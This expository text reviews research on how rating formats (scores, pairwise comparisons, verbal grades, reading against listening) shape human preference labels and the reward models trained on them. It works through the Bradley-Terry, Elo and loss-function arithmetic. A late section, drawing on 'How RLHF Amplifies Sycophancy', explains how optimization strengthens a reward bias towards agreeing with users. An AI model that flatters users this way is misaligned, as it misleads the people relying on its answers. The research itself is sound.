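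Bansal and colleagues also collected 1 to 7 scores with both responses in view and compared them with the scores given to each response alone. The two sets of scores disagreed about which response was better in 58% of 500 pairs. Both methods asked for a number, so the switch from numbers to choices can't be the cause. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. Noise could also produce much of this disagreement, but the study again didn't repeat either method to measure it.

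### Are comparisons more reliable?

Developers commonly train reward models on comparisons and keep any scores as extra information, according to Lambert. A common argument for using comparisons is that people find it easier to say which response is better than to score each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparing responses improved the labels. Pairs of students named the same winner slightly more often when comparing than when scoring, but they also chose opposite responses more often. When the researchers took the size of the differences into account, agreement was slightly higher for scores (a kappa of 0.48) than for comparisons (0.43).

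*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* reports a clearer advantage for comparisons, though for judging paintings rather than AI responses. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works, with five assigned to each category (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures). They scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on composition, colour and three other qualities. After a two-day break, they compared paintings in pairs on the same qualities and could declare a tie.

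The team turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings in a category and measured how well the five rankings matched. Kendall's W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

Each expert made far more comparisons than scores, and that alone would make the rankings from comparisons more stable. The team therefore also converted each expert's scores into wins, losses and ties for the same pairs the experts had compared. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs in the direct comparisons and 28.7% in the converted scores. Kappa was 0.373 for the comparisons and 0.306 for the converted scores.

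The smaller gap in kappa is the better guide to the effect of format, but it may still be too large. A five-point scale forces many ties between paintings that an expert would rank if asked, and each tie counts as a disagreement with any expert who scored the two paintings a point apart. A finer scale might have narrowed the gap. The experts also always scored first, so they already knew the paintings when they began comparing, even if the break helped them forget their scores. Scoring had an advantage too, because the experts could consult reference paintings for each score level throughout that phase, and most people labelling chatbot responses don't get such help.

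The comparisons were also much slower, taking about 108 hours of expert time while the scores took about 7. Each expert spent roughly seven hours on comparisons and under half an hour on scores. The ranking from a single expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' scores, which took about an hour and a half of work altogether, correlated at 0.91 with the full panel's scores. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable because each is measured against the full panel for its own format, but on a fixed budget it may be better to collect scores from more experts than comparisons from fewer.

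This difference in labelling work depends on the number of items. Fifty paintings make 1,225 possible pairs, and the experts judged 612 of them in each category. With two chatbot responses per prompt, there is only one pair, so a labelling project can replace two scores with one comparison.

### Using both

Comparisons alone don't show how good anything is, so *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* combines them with scores. It uses the comparisons to order the paintings and a few scores on which the experts agreed to place them on the scale.

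The method starts with Elo, the rating system from chess. Every painting begins with a rating of 1,500, and each comparison moves the two paintings' ratings according to how surprising the result was:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + K(o_{ij} - E_{ij})$$

Here *q* is the rating of painting *i*, and *E* is the result that the current ratings predict. The actual result, *o*, is 1 if painting *i* beats painting *j*, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. *K* sets the size of the step and starts at 32 for most pairs. If two paintings have equal ratings, *E* is 0.5, so with *K* at 32 the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16.

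The ratings now have an order but no fixed meaning. To supply one, the team picked up to six "anchor" paintings for each category and quality, ideally two each at scores of 2, 3 and 4, choosing those on which the experts' scores differed least. Each anchor has a target rating, with 400 points between one score level and the next. After every pass through the comparisons, the method moves each anchor 15% of the way back to its target. An anchor with a target of 1,900 that has slipped to 1,700 would return to 1,730. Finally, an S-shaped curve converts all the ratings to scores between 1 and 5:

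$$\hat{s}_i = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(a q_i + b)}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* are those that best fit the anchors' original scores.

As a check, the team repeated the process with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of final scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, or 0.28 without anchors. The close match shows that the choice of calculation matters little, but it doesn't show that the final scores are correct, because both methods used the same comparisons and anchors. If the experts agreed on the anchors but were all too generous, both sets of final scores would be too high.

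Dsouza and Kovatchev gained less from simply pooling the two kinds of label. They converted each student's pair of scores into a graded comparison and added it to the direct comparisons, which doubled the number of labels for each pair of responses. Overall agreement barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the items where students had already agreed, alpha fell from 0.72 to 0.55. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats don't complement each other. But alpha measures how closely individual labels match, and an average of four labels can be steadier than an average of two even if the labels match no better. Finding out whether pooling helps would require testing the averages against new judgments.

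### Reading against listening

Broukhim and colleagues had some people read AI responses and others listen to them, while keeping the answer format the same. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two responses, and used speech software to turn the responses into audio. All 94 participants read the earlier conversation as text, rated the two responses one after the other on PRISM's 100-point slider, and then chose the better one or declared a tie.

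Readers and listeners gave the higher average score to the same response in 53 of the 100 exchanges, about what chance would produce. Like the 60% figure, this needs a baseline, but the study had no second group of readers to show how often two groups of readers would agree. There is still some evidence that audio made a real difference, because a statistical model fitted the individual scores significantly better when it allowed the effect of audio to vary between exchanges. Audio seems to have helped one response in some exchanges and the other response in others, without favouring either overall.

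The winner changed in 68% of exchanges where the user's message made sense only in light of the previous turn, and in 35% of the rest. Listeners and readers may have given different weight to how well a response followed on from the conversation. In their written reasons, listeners used words such as "user" and "help" more often, while readers more often mentioned "detail".

The same gap in scores meant different things in the two groups. Readers who chose a winner had scored the two responses 41.7 points apart on average (median 34), while listeners who chose one had scored them 27.9 points apart (median 20). A developer who turned scores into pairs and treated any gap under 30 points as a tie would discard more than half of the listeners' stated preferences but less than half of the readers'. In both groups, people who declared a tie had usually given the responses nearly equal scores,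 with an average gap of three to four points. Scores and choices can evidently match well when the same person gives both in quick succession, though people may simply have been staying consistent with the scores they had just given.

Part of the difference came from the computer voice. In follow-up experiments on 30 of the exchanges, the gap between readers and listeners persisted with two other fairly flat voices but shrank by about 61% with the most expressive one. That voice also spoke at a different speed and came from different software, so expressiveness may not be the only reason.

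Readers and listeners both scored the second response higher than the first, a risk whenever raters judge responses in sequence. Both groups also gave longer responses higher scores, but the effect of length was about 40% larger for readers. Length may persuade listeners less because they can't skim a response or see at a glance how long it is.

Finally, listeners' scores averaged about seven points higher than those the original PRISM participants had given the same responses, while the new readers' scores were almost the same as the originals. A developer who pooled text and audio scores without correcting for this difference would value some responses more highly just because people had heard them.

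## Where format effects are largest

Format probably matters most when raters have no strong preference. A rater who thinks one response is far better than another will probably say so whether the tool asks for scores, grades or a choice, but a rater who can barely separate them might answer differently when the format changes. A preference may be weak because the responses are about equally good or good in different ways, or because the subject is unfamiliar or the rater has no settled view on it. Much of the evidence shows that people's answers vary without showing that format is the cause.

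The Bradley–Terry model gives one reason to expect a change of format to affect close pairs most. Suppose switching formats adds 0.41 to response A's lead over response B.

| A's lead before the switch | Share choosing A before | Share choosing A after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60.1% | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 80.4% | 7.3 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 91.8% | 3.7 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% | 1.5 points |

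The switch adds the same amount in every row, but it changes far more choices when the responses are equal. Scores may not follow this pattern. Renumbering the German success ladder raised the average answer by about a point, and this arithmetic doesn't imply that such a shift would occur only among people with weak opinions.

### Options of nearly equal value

Most early experiments on the attraction effect used a target and a competitor of about equal value, so people lost little or nothing by switching between them. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, tested what happens when one option is worth more than the other.

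In their first experiment, 47 students and staff at the University of Manchester chose among three gambles. Green squares in a grid of 100 showed the chance of winning, and red squares in a second grid showed the prize. Participants could look at only one gamble at a time, for five seconds in total. In some sets, the two main gambles were worth the same on average, such as a 44% chance of winning 25 and a 20% chance of winning 55, both worth 11. In others, their average values differed by 3, 6 or 9.

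Each person made 256 choices, and each gamble was the target half the time. Farmer and colleagues subtracted the competitor's share of choices from the target's. Without a decoy effect, the result should average zero, even if people strongly prefer one of the gambles. The researchers report the effect as Cohen's *d*, the average divided by the standard deviation across participants. It was 0.50 when the gambles were worth the same and 0.45 when their values differed by 3. At differences of 6 and 9, it fell to 0.21 and 0.17, neither significantly different from zero.

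The second experiment had no time limit and showed all the options together. Separate groups of students, 143 in all, saw the gambles as grids, read them as sentences with numbers, or chose the largest of three rectangles. The table gives Cohen's *d* for each group. A negative value means that people chose the target less often than the competitor.

| How much more the better option was worth | Grids | Numbers | Rectangles |
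|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.47 | 0.40 | −0.21 (not significant) |
| 300% | 0.40 | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.84 |

With numbers, the effect shrank from the largest in the table to nothing. The reported 0.91 may be too high, since the test statistic published with it implies about 0.76, but the decline is clear with either value. The −0.84 looks large only because almost everyone made the same choice. People picked the largest rectangle in 98.6% of those choices, and a few careless clicks on the decoy account for most of the rest.

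With grids, the decoy effect was still detectable when one gamble was worth four times as much as the other, although this depended on leaving out seven people who often chose the decoy. Numbers may therefore strengthen the effect when options are close in value and weaken it when they are far apart. This is a guess, because Farmer and colleagues compared the formats across separate groups and report no test of the difference between them. Their experiments show that the decoy effect shrinks as the gap in value grows, but they don't show that the format effect does. They also present the lower-value choices as costly, but participants received £7 or course credit, apparently whatever they chose.

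A decoy may give useful information to people who can't calculate values exactly. Farmer and colleagues take this explanation for the fading from related work by Howes and others. Suppose someone can tell only which chances and prizes are larger. The target beats the decoy on both, so it must be worth more. The competitor, with a bigger prize but a smaller chance, could be worth more than both, less than both, or somewhere in between. The target is worth more than the competitor in two of these three cases, so if the cases are equally likely, the target is the better bet. A person who can see that one gamble is worth four times as much as the other doesn't need this clue. The explanation would also fit the finding that the effect persists more with grids, since multiplying shaded squares is hard.

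The closest evidence about format itself is Müller's small experiment with a simulated chemical plant, in which numbers and graphs led to different decisions mainly at the middle level of cost, where the right decision was least obvious. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets, however, students reported preferences just as strong for the choices that their prices later contradicted as for their other choices, so a format effect can evidently be large even when a preference feels strong.

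### What noise alone predicts

Bansal and colleagues varied the answer format and found that the pairs on which scores and comparisons disagreed tended to be close. The gap in scores was about as small when the comparison group declared a tie as when it chose the opposite winner. GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels showed a weaker version of this pattern, with an average gap of 1.22 points when the formats picked the same winner and 1.12 when they didn't. Bansal and colleagues suggest that when two responses are close, raters decide by focusing on a particular quality, such as accuracy rather than coherence.

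Random error would produce the same pattern. Suppose that format has no effect at all, and each format picks the better response with probability *p*, independently of the other. The chance that they disagree is:

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2p(1-p)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry probabilities in the first table, the two formats would disagree on 50% of pairs when the responses are equal, 39% when the lead is 1, 21% when it is 2 and 9% when it is 3. Disagreements would therefore be more common on close pairs even if the format had no effect on the labels.

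Bansal and colleagues' measure of closeness strengthens this pattern. They used the same scores to determine both the winner and the size of the gap, so a win due to chance was usually narrow. Ratings from a third group would measure closeness more independently, but random error would still cause more disagreement on close pairs.

Only a consistent shift toward one option can distinguish a format effect from random error. If A and B are equally good, random error makes the formats disagree half the time, but A still wins half its comparisons in each. A format effect of 0.41 would raise A's share to 60% in one format, but the formats would still disagree 50% of the time, so a developer who looked only at the disagreement rate would miss the effect. Farmer and colleagues' measure already accounts for direction, because careless choices favour the target and the competitor equally.

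### Questions without a settled view

Some raters may have no preference for a format to change. Ghafouri and colleagues take this idea from Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. They divide preference labels into four types:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. It contains nothing worth learning.
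- A **constructed preference** is a judgment that someone puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. It contains some information but may change on another occasion.
- A **measurement artefact** comes from a failure in the measuring process, such as a confusing scale or a response the rater didn't read. Format artefacts would belong here.
- A **genuine preference** stays stable over time and across equivalent wordings, although some genuine preferences are still unsettled.

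Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these in two datasets. In PRISM, people used a slider to rate chatbot responses. For *PluriHarms* (2026), raters who were all based in the United States scored the harmfulness of English prompts from 0 to 100.

The team used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% of those in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

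Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses, so in the others the person may have liked one response more. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of prompts. The team judged that four of those pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. On the three pairs it judged equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

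An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of about 44,000 pairs. Many of these pairs are probably different models' responses to the same prompt, so scoring one 80 and the other 40 isn't inconsistent.

### Forty-four repeated ratings

The strictest test used cases in which the same person rated the same response by the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 pairs of such ratings that differed by 15 to 90 points (35 on average) and classified each pair by hand.

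| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A stock reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person | 63, 85 |

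People's views of "Hi there! How can I help you today?" are unlikely to change, so the team called the first case a non-attitude. But the difference in scores could have other explanations. For example, the rater may have scored the greeting higher when it appeared beside a poor reply than when it appeared beside a better one.

The team classified as non-attitudes all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, seven of the eight involving factual questions, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative and other tasks. This split is partly due to the method, because the team considered whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content before classifying a case. Because they classified only inconsistent ratings, the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are.

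Ghafouri and colleagues are most concerned about moral and political judgments, where people may lack settled views on what a chatbot should say. Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to capture disagreement over values, but only four of the 44 cases involved such judgments. This is because people repeat greetings such as "Hello" more often than moral or political questions, such as those about slavery.

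Neither dataset shows that numbers caused the instability, because both used scores of up to 100 and neither had a group that answered in words. PRISM's raters never saw a number, so the 10, 50 and 100 for the greeting were positions on a slider. A coarser scale would also hide some of the variation. A seven-point scale over the same range has steps of about 16 points, so two ratings 15 points apart would usually fall on the same step or neighbouring ones.

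The team also surveyed 15 people, which came closer to testing how a question is asked. One version of a question was "How much do you like this answer?" and another was "How much do you prefer this response?" However, they report wording effects only for two pairs of harm prompts, where the prompts changed and the question stayed the same.

### Removing the less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. This result depends on an unusual measure of consistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts:

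$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of the same size}}$$

A low ratio means the person gives similar ratings to different prompts on the same theme, which isn't the same as giving one prompt the same rating twice. One PluriHarms prompt asks how a school records grades, and another asks what personal details it holds on its pupils. Someone who rates the second as more harmful has a higher ratio than someone who gives both a 90, but may be the more careful rater.

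This could also help explain the 13-point gap in harm ratings (see the opening section) between the more and less consistent raters. People who rate everything in a worrying category as very harmful will be both uniform and strict. The correlation between the ratio and a person's average harm rating was −0.65.

To count changed verdicts, the team repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, using a score of 50 as the cutoff for "harmful". Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The team doesn't explain how these counts produce the headline figure of 18.6%. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while 17 and 11 together are 18.6% of about 150. If the second calculation is right, the 18.6% includes verdicts that changed when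 the team removed the *more* consistent raters.

If raters split almost evenly on a prompt, removing any half of them could change the majority. Removing randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 changes to expect by chance.

### Could better statistics or more careful raters solve this?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of rater error would be useful but not enough to handle these problems, because different failures need different remedies. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn, whereas a non-attitude gives it nothing to learn. They add that errors leaning towards leniency won't average out, but this second argument is weaker because it relies on the inconsistency ratio.

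Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies. The team reports that they persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that they varied with the content and wording of prompts. But attentive people can still lose concentration on particular items, as the raters who gave middling or high scores to a repeated message apparently did. Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation between raters, so a developer couldn't easily screen out inconsistent people in advance.

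They also reject the objection that checks cost too much, since a developer can learn something by repeating a small share of items. They concede that as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, they may come to rely less on human preferences. They also concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets or whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

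### Responses that are good in different ways

Even a careful rater can score the same response differently when its qualities conflict. One PRISM participant asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings and got advice on writing a cookbook. The participant scored the reply 100 once and 50 another time, perhaps because it was useful but didn't follow the request. Ghafouri and colleagues classified this and 13 other cases as constructed preferences, mostly because a rater could reasonably judge the response by more than one standard.

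These cases show instability under a single format, but they can't establish that conflicting standards cause it, because the team used such conflicts to identify constructed preferences.

A better reason to expect format to matter here is that a format that changes the weight of each feature can reverse a preference only if each response is better on at least one feature. In the earlier example, P was more accurate and Q more detailed, so the winner depended on the weights. If Q had also been less detailed than P, P would have won with any weights. The experiments on choosing, matching and rating show that such shifts in weight occur, but they mostly gave every participant a trade-off, so they don't show whether the effect of format grows as the trade-off becomes harder.

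### Unfamiliar material

People may also rely more on how information looks when they don't understand it. The three pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms fit this idea. Five percent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart to two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied. The share was 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software and 24% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people without technical knowledge may be unable to judge the harm and respond to alarming words instead.

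But the team didn't compare experts with other raters, and the subjects differ in more than familiarity. Almost everyone considered the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, with an average rating of 6 for each, which left little room for large differences. The reactor requests may not be quite equivalent, since their averages were 80 and 65. The wording of the prompts changed while the scale stayed the same, so this is evidence of sensitivity to wording, not to numbers or verbal grades.

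Hsee and colleagues' experiment on judging programmers is better evidence that unfamiliarity makes people's judgments depend on how they are asked, although it varied the number of candidates people saw, not the answer format. Familiarity doesn't seem to have done much to reduce the difference between numbers and graphs in Hasan and colleagues' study, since that difference appeared only for the two everyday products. A direct test for labelling would have specialists and non-specialists rate the same technical responses, with half of each group using numbers and half using words.

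## What a reward model inherits from the format

A rating format can change many labels without much changing the reward model trained on them. Training averages out some distortions and builds others into the reward. The outcome depends mostly on whether a distortion correlates with some feature of the response text, because the reward model learns from that text.

### The parts of a score

Suppose rater *i* gives response *j* a score. We can write that score as a sum:

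$$s_{ij} = a_i + h(v_j) + b\,x_j + e_{ij}$$

- *v* is how much raters really value the response, which is what the developer wants to know.
- *h* is the stretch that the scale applies to that value, for instance by squeezing poor responses together and spreading good ones apart.
- *a* is the rater's offset, such as Ana's habit of giving higher scores than Ben.
- *x* is a feature of the response, such as the number of items in a list, and *b* is the extra credit that this format gives the feature, beyond what raters value in it.
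- *e* is random error.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) compare two models of rater bias in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. In the older model, a score is the true value plus a bias specific to that response plus error. If the bias is large enough, an inferior response gets the highest average score, and more data won't make it possible to identify the best one. They consider this unrealistic, because a rater's bias shouldn't prevent the rater from recognizing the best option on average. In their own model, bias can only stretch the scale, so the best response still gets the highest average score.

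The preference reversals described earlier are evidence against that restriction. Students chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the long shot. Stretching a single scale can't explain this, because it wouldn't change the order of the two bets.

### What drops out

Subtracting one rater's scores for two responses removes that rater's offset, but if different raters score the responses, the difference between their offsets remains and can reverse the order, as it did with Ana and Ben. A direct comparison avoids this problem because one person judges both responses.

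The worked examples published by Bansal and colleagues list different workers as scoring the two responses, so offsets (differences in how strictly raters score) could have affected which response won. If a project assigns raters at random, offsets favour each response equally often and act like extra noise. They do more harm when strict raters get a particular kind of response. If one strict team scored every answer containing code, a reward model trained on those scores could learn to give code lower scores.

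A stretch keeps responses in the same order but changes the distances between them. In an example from Ji and colleagues, true values run from 0 to 1 and the average score is the square of the true value. True values of 0.1 and 0.2 get average scores of 0.01 and 0.04, while 0.8 and 0.9 get 0.64 and 0.81. The true values in each pair are 0.1 apart, but the gap between average scores is nearly six times as large for the second pair.

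Squaring the scores makes no difference to software that only picks the highest-scoring response to a prompt, but it can matter when training rewards a style whose results vary. Suppose cautious answers are always worth 0.6, while bold answers are worth 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half. Cautious answers have the higher average, 0.6 compared with 0.55. After squaring, bold answers average 0.425 and cautious ones 0.36, so training would push a chat model towards bold answers.

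Ji and colleagues also assume that a better response always gets a higher average score. The assumption fails when a good response and an excellent one both get the top score, and no later calculation can recover their order.

### What stays

Random error averages out of scores, and offsets often do too, but the format term, *b* times *x*, remains as extra credit for the feature. A regression model learns this credit as part of the average score for responses of a given kind. A comparison model learns it as part of the difference between two responses whenever one has more of the feature than the other.

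Responses P and Q from the earlier example show how this can reverse which response gets the higher reward. P scored 8 for accuracy and 4 for detail, and Q scored 5 and 8. One format led raters to weight the two features equally, and the other led them to put 70% of the weight on accuracy. If we treat a point of value as a unit in the Bradley–Terry formula, we get the following labels.

| | P's value minus Q's | Share of raters choosing P |
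|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −0.5 | 38% |
| 70% on accuracy | 0.9 | 71% |

A reward model trained on labels from the first format would give Q a higher reward than P, and training on labels from the second format would reverse that order. In the equation, the second format adds 0.2 times the difference between a response's accuracy and detail scores (accuracy minus detail). P gains 0.8 and Q loses 0.6, so the gap between them changes by 1.4. Accuracy and detail are both features of the text, so the model can apply the same shift to responses that no rater has seen.

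Collecting more labels in the same format would make the estimate more precise without reducing the bias. Suppose two responses are equally good but the format leads 60% of raters to choose the one with a list. With 100 choices, the fitted reward gap is 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.20. With 10,000 choices, the gap is still 0.41, but the standard error falls to about 0.02. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves that, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the usual comparison loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the data, and this holds even when the data are biased.

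A reward model can't learn a distortion tied to something missing from its input. If raters tend to favour whichever response they read last, and the tool shuffles the order, a model that scores each response alone can't link the bias to the text. The bias then only moves the preference rates for some pairs closer to 50%.

A model that reads both responses in order is more exposed to position bias. Raters in HelpSteer2-Preference chose the second response somewhat more often than the first. Wang and colleagues trained one such model on this data to write out a comparison and name the better response. Adding a copy of each pair with the responses reversed raised its accuracy from 86.8% to 88.1%. They attribute the gain to reduced position bias, though the copies also gave the model more training examples.

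### How the losses use a label

For regression, the loss that training minimizes is the squared distance between the reward *r* and the score *s*:

$$L_{\text{regression}} = (r - s)^2$$

Bansal and colleagues use a variant that rescales both the score and the model's output to between 0 and 1.

For comparisons, the loss depends on how far the preferred response's reward, *r*₊, exceeds the other's, *r*₋:

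$$L_{\text{comparison}} = -\log \sigma(r_+ - r_-), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the preferred response's reward is 1 higher than the other's and rises to 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

The Llama 2 team's method for using the strength of a preference subtracts a margin *m* from the lead:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_+ - r_- - m)$$

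In HelpSteer2-Preference, *m* is the grade's number, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". With *m* at 1, a lead of 1 now costs 0.69, so the model must separate the responses further to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues' own method multiplies the ordinary loss by *m* instead, so it doesn't demand a particular distance:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(r_+ - r_-)$$

Under these formulas, the reward depends partly on how a verbal grade is worded. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A, 40 choose B, and all of them use the same grade. The table shows the reward gap between A and B that minimizes each loss.

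| Grade everyone uses | Plain comparison | With margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| "Better" | 0.41 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| "Much better" | 0.41 | 2.32 | 0.41 |

If new guidelines moved everyone from "slightly better" to "better", the margin method would nearly double the gap, although no rater had switched sides. With the scaled loss, the gap changes only when the two sides use different grades. If A's 60 supporters said "much better" and B's 40 said "slightly better", the gap that minimizes this loss would be 1.50. Teams that keep only the winner avoid both effects, but a format that changes who wins affects them as much as anyone else.

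*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) considers another conversion, in which "slightly better" becomes a probability of 0.75. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% chance means a reward gap of 1.10, while 60% would mean a gap of 0.41. Because developers choose this probability, the paper proposes telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. This ties the words to a number, but it also changes the question, because raters must now estimate other people's opinions as well as form their own.

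Regression models also learn the absolute level of the scores. Wang and colleagues' models usually give rewards between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so developers can use a cutoff to filter responses. A format that raises all scores, as renumbering the German success ladder did, would let more responses past that cutoff. Comparison models learn only differences, so they have no absolute level to shift. Wang and colleagues' best comparison model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on a benchmark.

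### How optimization can enlarge a small bias

Even a gap of 0.41 can matter, because the chat model is trained to get high rewards, not to reproduce the raters' 60–40 split. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effects of a bias towards agreeing with the user. Their mathematics applies to any feature of a response, including one that a rating format favours.

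With the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, the ideal chat model gives each response its starting probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

A higher β means stronger pressure towards reward. Suppose half the starting model's responses contain a list, a list adds 0.41 to the reward, and the responses are otherwise equal. After training, lists appear in 60% of responses if β is 1, 84% if β is 4, and 98% if β is 10.

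Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating *n* responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward (Best-of-n). In the list example, where lists are the only difference, this would choose a list whenever at least one of the *n* responses contained one. Real responses also differ in quality, so a response without a list can get the highest reward. If the rest of the reward varied across responses with a standard deviation of 1, Best-of-64 would choose a list about 73% of the time.

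Shapira and colleagues prove that Best-of-n makes a feature more common when that feature is overrepresented among the highest-reward responses. Responses with a feature can have a higher average reward and still be rare among the very highest-reward responses, so weak optimization may make the feature more common while strong optimization makes it less common. The change is small when the starting model almost always or almost never produces the feature. Their analysis uses the preferences of a whole population of raters instead of a limited sample, so the bias they describe isn't caused by having too few labels.

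Their experiments found that agreement received higher rewards on many prompts, and these reward gaps shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from increasing, which is a penalty on agreement. A developer could similarly penalize a feature that a rating format favours, but would first have to identify it.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the same concern about the conditions under which people label. If those conditions shift raters' answers in a consistent direction, the learned reward may contain the shift and optimization may strengthen it. The paper cites a precedent from image recognition, where classifiers exaggerated the links between gender and activities in their training photographs. Both this argument and the derivation above assume a consistent shift, and neither measures one caused by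 a rating scale.

### Scores and comparisons of the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference comes closest to a controlled comparison with human labels. Earlier score and comparison datasets contained different prompts and responses, so nobody could tell whether a difference between reward models came from the labels or the material. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same responses and trained reward models that all started from Llama 3.1 70B. Filtering the comparisons left 6,766 pairs for training.

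The models were tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks covering chat, safety and reasoning. Each task has one response marked as better and one marked as worse, and the reward model is right if it gives the better one a higher reward.

| Labels and training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores, regression | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, strength as a margin | 91.5% |
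| Comparisons, strength as a weight | 92.7% |
| Scores first, then comparisons with strength as a weight | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that label format matters little as long as training makes full use of the labels. The best comparison method came within 0.3 points of regression, and combining the two did slightly better than either. How training used preference strength mattered even less when the team trained chat models directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The three versions of the comparison loss scored 52.6, 52.8 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of chat models with a margin of error of about three points.

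However, a format effect was unlikely to appear in these data because the raters always scored the responses just before comparing them. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the final preference, and similar labels should produce similar reward models. Using separate groups of raters, or a long break between the two tasks, would have been a stronger test for a format effect.

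RewardBench also can't detect a distortion that both formats share, and its labels have tendencies of their own. Wang and colleagues' best model came within 2.2 points of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on the parts of the hardest chat category where humans had decided the right answers. It was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind where GPT-4 had decided them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences, because its training data included GPT-4's judgments. If so, a reward model can learn a labeller's preferences and then score higher on a test labelled by the same labeller.

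No one seems to have published a replication of the HelpSteer2-Preference comparison.

### When the judge uses the same format

Bansal and colleagues found a larger difference between formats, and which format did better depended on how they measured success. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons. Each model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new instructions. Judges compared the chosen responses with answers by DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and a tie counted as half a win. The table shows how many percentage points higher the win rate was for each reward model's choices than for an Alpaca response picked at random.

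| How people judged the responses | Gain with score labels | Gain with comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Scoring | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues report that reward models do better when people evaluate them in the same format they were trained on, which they call evaluation inconsistency. Training on comparisons looked twice as good as training on scores when people compared responses, while training on scores came out slightly ahead when people scored them.

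The first row is much stronger evidence than the second. With 553 instructions, chance alone gives each win rate a standard error of about two points. The 5.9-point gap between the two reward models could be luck but probably isn't, while the 0.7-point gap could easily be luck. Based on the human judgments alone, the advantage of comparison labels disappeared under scoring but didn't clearly reverse.

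The reward models also learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels, because the researchers had too few human labels to train on. They told GPT-3.5-Turbo to think step by step before giving a score, but to print only its choice when making a comparison. Some of the difference between the two sets of labels may therefore come from the reasoning before the scores rather than from the rating format.

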